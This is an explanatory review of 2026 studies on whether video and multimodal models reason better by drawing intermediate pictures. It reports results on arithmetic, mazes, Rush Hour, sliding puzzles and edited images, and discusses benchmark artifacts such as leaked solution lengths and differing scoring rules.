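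### What a frame has to show

Generating in order helps only if the model can find what it needs in the earlier frames. A picture of a ball in flight shows its position but not its speed, and a highlighted number in a sum doesn't show the running total. In *Memento*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained video models to draw the missing information into the picture. For 9 + 5 + 6 + 8 + 3, the model writes 14 + 6 + 8 + 3 on the next line, then 20 + 8 + 3, and so on. In a maze, it colours the cells the ball has visited, and for a bouncing ball, it draws a trail whose shape shows the speed.

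The model generates the video as a series of short clips, one for each step. Each clip starts from the last frame of the previous one, and the model's only other input is the original instruction. This is close to the inductive version of Chain-of-Sketch, but with a clip in place of each drawing. Tian and colleagues tested the added notes and the separate clips, alone and together, on four-step problems.

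| Task | Neither | Notes only | Separate clips only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 7% | 4% | 0% | 93% |
| Multiplication | 13% | 12% | 14% | 73% |
| Turning a die | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Maze with four stops | 37% | 60% | 46% | 89% |
| Ball under gravity | 29% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| Ball in a six-sided box | 7% | 9% | 1% | 29% |
| Average | 16% | 18% | 12% | 66% |

All four versions were trained on the same problems and generated the same number of frames. Notes alone hardly helped with arithmetic, because the model drew each intermediate result at the same time as the results that depended on it. Separate clips alone worsened results on the bouncing-ball problems, because the model lost the ball's speed at each cut. The version with neither feature still averaged 16% when given 200 denoising steps instead of 50.

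Each clip also had to be short enough to contain only one step. On sums with eight additions, the full method was right 93% of the time with eight clips but 16% with four. The balls remained difficult because small errors in position and speed carried over from clip to clip. With eight steps, the success rate in the six-sided box fell to 8%.

Tian and colleagues designed the notes by hand for every task and trained a separate model for each number of steps. The software also fixed the number of clips in advance, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model trained on four steps could continue to eight, the way the inductive scratchpads could continue on longer problems.

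Training can also teach a model about hidden information that the video never shows. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models predict nine turns of a small Rubik's Cube with only three of its faces visible. More training compute steadily reduced pixel error, but models with lower pixel error did not reliably track the cube better. When the researchers also trained a 20-million-parameter model on the cube's exact state, its share of correct frames rose from 31.1% to 67.3% with the same amount of training data.

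## Do general-purpose models gain from the images they draw while reasoning?

Many of the successful models so far learned from examples which picture to draw at each step. A general-purpose model usually has no such training, but it can still draw pictures while solving a puzzle if the prompt asks for them. It may then draw a picture that doesn't match its own move, or draw the right picture and misread it. The final answer doesn't show which error occurred, so researchers replace the model's drawings with correct ones, called oracle images. If accuracy rises, the model's drawings were part of the problem, but if it stays low, the model can't use even correct pictures.

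### Puzzles that are hard to put into words

*MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer et al., 2026) introduces five puzzles that people tend to solve by picturing them. In Form Board, the model chooses the pieces that fill an outline. In Hinge Folding, it turns a chain of hinged shapes until the chain matches a target. In Paper Fold, it works out where the holes are after a sheet is folded, punched and unfolded. Sliding Puzzle is a scrambled photograph with one tile missing. In Rush Hour, cars block a red car's way out of a parking lot, and a car that moves keeps going forwards or backwards until it hits something. The cars stand at odd angles, so a model can't reduce the lot to a short list of grid cells. Each puzzle has five levels, which take one to five steps, with 30 examples per level.

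The researchers compared models that reason only in text with related models that also generate images. The match was especially close for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because they used the same image-generating version for both conditions and accepted only answers without pictures in one and only answers with pictures in the other. Drawing pictures did not consistently improve performance, and the models that drew them often did worse than their text-only counterparts. At level 5, every model scored at or below chance on every puzzle, and some fell below chance because they stopped too early.

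Most of the difficulty arose before the models had to work through many steps. Even at level 1, Form Board was the only task on which any model other than Gemini 3 Pro reliably beat chance. The drawings also introduced errors, such as cars that appeared or vanished and new exits in the walls. These errors accumulated from one picture to the next, as they do in long written calculations.

Replacing the pictures with hidden vectors made little difference. After training on 1,000 Rush Hour puzzles, the Mirage system solved 50% of level 3 puzzles with the vectors and 43% with text alone. At level 4, it solved 27% with the vectors and 40% with text alone. Each level had 30 puzzles, so these gaps are two and four puzzles. The usual remedies for weak reasoning didn't help on Rush Hour either. Zeller and colleagues tried solved examples, 57 versions of the prompt, software tools and a larger reasoning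 budget. With the larger budget, GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens on average, but its accuracy hardly changed.

To find out whether the models were simply bad at planning, the researchers described Rush Hour in text, giving the size of the lot, the position of the exit, and each car's centre, length, width, angle and direction of travel. A person would find it very tedious to work out from these numbers which cars will collide, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro now did as well as people who saw the picture. Those people were five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper. They had up to 30 seconds per puzzle and solved more than 60% at the hardest level. Working from the picture, Gemini 3 Pro did only about as well as the students did in their first five to ten seconds. The two models could plan the moves, so their main weakness was getting information out of the picture.

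Generating pictures also costs far more than generating text. A video from Veo 3.1 cost $3.20 per puzzle, more than 21 times as much as an answer with pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 15 cents) and more than 60,000 times as much as a text-only answer (about 0.005 cents), although the three did about equally well.

### Correct pictures that models can't use

The oracle images for these puzzles show the correct solution one step at a time. With these images, the image-generating versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored far above both chance and the text-only versions on Form Board. Form Board is the easiest case because the last image shows the right pieces inside the outline, so the model only has to name them. On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, the image-generating versions only matched the text-only ones, even with the correct images.

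On the two planning puzzles, the models did not reliably beat chance even when they were given correct pictures. This is surprising because the pictures left them nothing to plan. In Rush Hour, for example, a model could get the whole answer by comparing each picture with the one before and noting which car had moved. Showing the pictures one at a time, in case several at once were confusing, did not improve the results much.

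GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which produce only text, gained considerably more from the same oracle images than the image-generating models did. So learning to generate images doesn't seem to make a model better at interpreting them.

Zeller and colleagues also checked whether a model's pictures agreed with its words. They used a program to work out the moves from the pictures generated for Rush Hour, then compared them with the moves listed in text. About half of the puzzles solved at the easiest level were solved only in the pictures or only in the text, whereas both should solve the same puzzles if the model were reading its answer off its drawings. The pictures did better at level 1, and the text did better from level 2 onwards. Gemini 3 Pro's image version was nearly twice as accurate in text as Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but its words and pictures disagreed on a larger share of the puzzles.

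### One grid or many pictures?

A drawing can show a step in the solution or make the original picture easier to read. In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026), Zhu, Kan and colleagues compare these two uses on six kinds of puzzle: mazes, Sokoban, a parking puzzle like Rush Hour but on a regular grid, a sliding-block puzzle called Klotski, a game of removing matching pairs of fruit, and a task in which the model names the letters along a path. The researchers sorted 100 puzzles of each kind into easy, medium and hard by the length of the shortest solution. The model has to give a complete solution, so it can't gain much by guessing.

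The comparison has several conditions, or protocols. In the basic one, the model reasons only in text. In a second, it first draws a coordinate grid over the puzzle and then reasons in text using that picture. In a third, it chooses one move at a time and draws the new position after each. In a fourth, it draws the whole solution in a single picture, for example as a red line through a maze. The grid and step-by-step protocols also have versions in which the researchers supply the correct image.

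The table gives results for Nano Banana 2, a newer version of Google's image editor, on the easy puzzles. The last column gives the average across all six kinds of puzzle.

| What the model works with | Maze | All six puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 35% | 22.5% |
| A grid it draws itself | 55% | 45.0% |
| Its own picture after each move | 10% | 15.0% |
| Its own picture of the whole solution | 15% | 17.5% |
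| A correct grid | 85% | 72.5% |
| A correct picture after each move | 20% | 21.7% |

One drawing of a grid raised accuracy on the mazes by 20 points, while drawing every step lowered it by 25. The scores for easy puzzles differ by multiples of five points, which suggests that there were only 20 puzzles of each kind. The gain on mazes would then be four puzzles, though the grid helped on all six kinds.

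A grid gives every cell a name, which lets the model turn the picture into coordinates and carry out the steps in words. It therefore does part of what the researchers did for Rush Hour when they described the puzzle in text. Unlike a usual scratchpad, the grid contains no intermediate results and does not change as the solution proceeds.

The effect can be very large in stronger models. Four commercial models that answer in text received the correct images for hard mazes, which take 18 to 30 moves. This table shows the percentage of mazes they solved.

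| Model | Text only | Correct grid | Correct picture after each move | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 72 | 0 | 50 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 28 | 92 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 82 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0 | 98 | 0 | 92 |

With the grid, Qwen3.6-Plus went from solving none of the hard mazes to almost all of them, so it must already have been able to plan such routes. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from the grid, perhaps because it could already read the mazes well enough.

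GPT-5.4's score fell from 74% to 0% when it was given accurate pictures of every step, partly because of how the test works. Each picture shows the result of the model's own move, good or bad, whereas the oracle images for Rush Hour show the correct path. The attempt ends as soon as the model makes an illegal move or uses more moves than the shortest solution, so a single wrong turn is enough to fail. A model that chose correctly 95% of the time would complete a 24-move maze in only 29% of attempts. When reasoning in text, the model can follow a dead end, notice the mistake and start again before it commits to an answer.

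The pictures also add very little information, because only the marker moves from one to the next and the model still has to decide which way to turn. The spreading colour in Chain-of-Sketch required no such choice. The poor results are therefore strong evidence against this kind of step image in mazes, but weaker evidence against visual scratchpads in general.

### Errors of drawing and errors of reading

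Zhu and colleagues also varied the quality of the picture and the ability of the model that receives it. They gave Qwen models of different sizes easy mazes, each with one additional picture: random noise, an image from a different maze, a grid drawn by Nano Banana 2, or a correct grid. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

| Model | No added picture | Noise | Different maze | Grid by Nano Banana 2 | Correct grid |
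|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.0 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 58.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.0 | 60.0 | 15.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 |

A plausible picture of the wrong maze hurt all but the smallest of these models more than noise did. Qwen3.6-Plus lost only 10 points with noise, which it could largely ignore, but 55 points with the wrong maze. Better drawing therefore doesn't steadily improve results, because a model that draws plausible but incorrect images can do worse than one that draws nonsense.

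The table shows errors in both reading and drawing. Given the same correct grid, the smallest model reaches 40% accuracy and the two largest reach 100%, so accuracy depends heavily on how well a model reads the grid. Qwen3.5-27B scores more than 40 points lower with a grid drawn by Nano Banana 2 than with a correct one, and errors in the drawing cause that drop.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reading is the main obstacle for current unified models. They tested eight open models on six kinds of puzzle and compared the models' own grids with correct ones. The models did better with the correct grid in only 12 of the 48 comparisons. But in most of the other 36, the model scored zero with either grid. The puzzle was too hard for the model in those cases, so we can't tell from them how much its drawing errors would otherwise have lowered its score. Drawing errors clearly mattered too for Nano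 Banana 2, which could solve some puzzles and went from 55% to 85% on easy mazes when it received a correct grid.

### When the test gives away the length

A model that draws one step at a time needs a rule for when to stop. Zhu and colleagues at first followed earlier benchmarks, which take the length of the shortest solution from the answer key and ask the model for exactly that many moves. They began to doubt this procedure because some models did just as well when noise replaced the pictures. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, solved 35.0% of easy mazes with noise after each step and 33.3% with pictures from Nano Banana 2.

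The solution length was a useful hint. An easy parking puzzle takes one to five moves. If nothing blocks the red car, a model that keeps moving it towards the exit will solve the puzzle, as long as the software stops it at the right moment. The researchers therefore removed the hint and had the model estimate after each move how many moves were left, ending the attempt when the estimate reached zero.

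Show-o2, an open unified model, solved 56.6% of the easy parking puzzles with its own step-by-step pictures when it had the hint, and none without it. LLaDA2.0-Uni's score fell from 40.0% to zero. Of the 48 combinations of open model and puzzle, only two still scored above zero, both at 5%. The new procedure is harder in one respect, because a model can now fail by misjudging when it has finished, so the old scores may have had some value, but they can't count as evidence that the pictures helped.

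GPT-5.4's 0% on hard mazes apparently came from the original procedure, so it failed in spite of this hint.

### Depending on a picture without gaining from it

Most of the puzzles in the first two studies are artificial. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,200 questions in 12 categories, including geometry, chemistry, arrangements of three-dimensional objects, robot control and everyday scenes. To find questions that need the image, they had one model describe each image in words and another try to answer from the description alone. They removed any question the second model got right in at least three of five attempts.

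The study has four settings. In the first, the model looks at the original image and reasons in text. In the second, it also specifies useful edits to the image, such as circling an object or drawing a line, but nobody makes them. In the third, a separate image editor makes the edits and returns the new image, which the model can use in its next step. In the fourth, the editor secretly changes something that matters for the answer. The tested model never draws, so the study measures whether it chooses useful drawings and how it uses them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

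| Model | Text | Edits specified only | Edits carried out | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Only o3 did better with the edited pictures than in every other condition, by 0.3 points. GPT-5.5, one of the two newest models in these studies, scored 5.6 points lower with the edited pictures than in text. Its largest loss was in geometry, where it got 81% right in text, 60% when it only specified edits and 46% when the editor carried them out. It got 55% right with the corrupted pictures, more than with the supposedly correct ones.

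All four models did worse with corrupted pictures than with the ordinary edited ones. Yan and colleagues use this to separate two things that are easy to confuse:

benefit = accuracy with edited pictures − accuracy without them

reliance = accuracy with edited pictures − accuracy with corrupted pictures

On three-dimensional scenes, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 80.5% right when it only specified the edits, 77.5% when it saw them carried out, and 64.5% when the pictures were corrupted. Its benefit from seeing the edits was therefore −3 points, and its reliance on the pictures was 13 points. A drop in accuracy after researchers corrupt a model's pictures shows that the model was using them, but doesn't show whether it would have done just as well without any.

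The models probably rely on their pictures more than these results suggest, because the corruption often failed. People checked 120 of the altered pictures and found that only 57% met all the criteria, such as changing something relevant while leaving the rest of the image alone. On the 68 questions with properly corrupted pictures, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, compared with 0.9 to 4.4 points in the full results. The corrupted pictures also changed 33% to 54% of answers, depending on the model, though some of these would probably have changed on a second run anyway.

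The measured benefit may also be too low, since the editor often left out the marks the models requested, drew them vaguely or put them in the wrong place. GPT-5.4 rated one important edit from each solution on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' choice of edit scored at least 0.96 on average, but the editor's execution scored only about 0.6. Human reviewers found most of these ratings at least partly reasonable.

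Bad drawing does not seem to be the only problem, because even accurate edits produced almost no net gain. Yan and colleagues looked separately at the edits that received the full score for execution. On three-dimensional scenes, seeing such an edit turned a wrong answer into a right one in 8.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 8.2%. When the edit had failed completely, the figures were 6.4% and 15.7%, so accurate drawing mostly prevented harm. These questions may not be the best test for a larger effect, because many of them require finding the right object or relation in the image and few need a long series of dependent steps.

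### Where drawing first seems to help

The most favourable results come from *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,000 questions from existing tests. Wen, Li and colleagues evaluated more than 30 models and asked those that could edit images to answer both directly and after generating a picture. They also found little benefit across the collection as a whole. Among seven open models tested both ways, only BAGEL improved, from 35.8% to 36.1%. The others lost between 0.1 and 8 points.

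Good drawings didn't guarantee better answers either. When GPT-4o worked with OpenAI's image generator on questions about spatial relations, its pictures scored an average of 4.35 out of 5 for how well they matched what the task required. But its accuracy was 27%, compared with 36% when it answered directly. GPT-4o rated the pictures itself, so the score may be too high.

In mazes and sliding puzzles, however, some models improved a lot. On these tasks, the model alternates between choosing a move and drawing the result. The table shows results for the five models that scored above 5% on at least one of the tasks.

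| Model | Maze: direct | Maze: with pictures | Sliding: direct | Sliding: with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 2.1% | 28.1% | 0.9% | 19.5% |
| Show-o2 | 14.2% | 17.8% | 13.7% | 18.3% |
| ILLUME+ | 6.9% | 12.9% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| OneCAT-3B | 8.4% | 7.4% | 11.2% | 3.1% |
| Ovis-U1 | 13.4% | 0.3% | 33.4% | 0.7% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the gains to the pictures working as a visual chain of thought, with each one recording the current state. But BAGEL showed no comparable gain in the study by Zhu and colleagues. It solved 5.0% of easy mazes in text and 6.6% with its own step-by-step pictures, and its score fell back to 5.0% when the researchers removed the hint about length.

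Differences in scoring probably explain part of this disagreement. According to Zhu and colleagues, the gains in *UniG2U-Bench* are in step-level accuracy, which gives credit for each move that matches a reference solution. Their own test requires every move to be right. In a maze that needs six moves, a model that gets three right scores 50% under the first rule and 0% under the second. Choosing among the four directions at random would match about a quarter of the moves, so BAGEL's 28.1% doesn't necessarily reflect any planning.

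The procedure in *UniG2U-Bench* also reveals the length of the solution when the model draws, because the model alternates between moves and pictures for as many steps as the puzzle requires. A model answering directly isn't told the length, and an answer of the wrong length loses credit when a program compares it with the reference move by move. This may be why BAGEL's direct score is far below what random moves would score.

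These differences can't explain everything, because Ovis-U1 followed the same procedure and lost almost all of its correct answers. BAGEL may simply draw more accurate pictures. On puzzles and games, its pictures averaged 2.66 out of 5 for matching the task, compared with 1.45 for Ovis-U1's. But Show-o2's pictures averaged only 1.06, close to the lowest possible rating, and its scores still rose by about four points on both tasks. Pictures that poor can hardly have been a useful record of the puzzle, so the procedure is the more likely source of Show-o2's gain.

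The collection also includes questions that require several steps of spatial reasoning across a set of photographs. On these, six of the seven models did better after generating a picture, and the average score rose from 24% to 30%. The models drew only one picture for each question, so the gain can't come from a known number of steps. Zhu and colleagues object to such tests because many are multiple-choice and unified models often score close to chance. An average of 24% is low enough for that objection to apply, and a gain of six points on about 100 questions is small. Still, apart from the grids, the improvement across most of the models is the best sign in these studies that a general-purpose model can benefit from a picture it drew itself.
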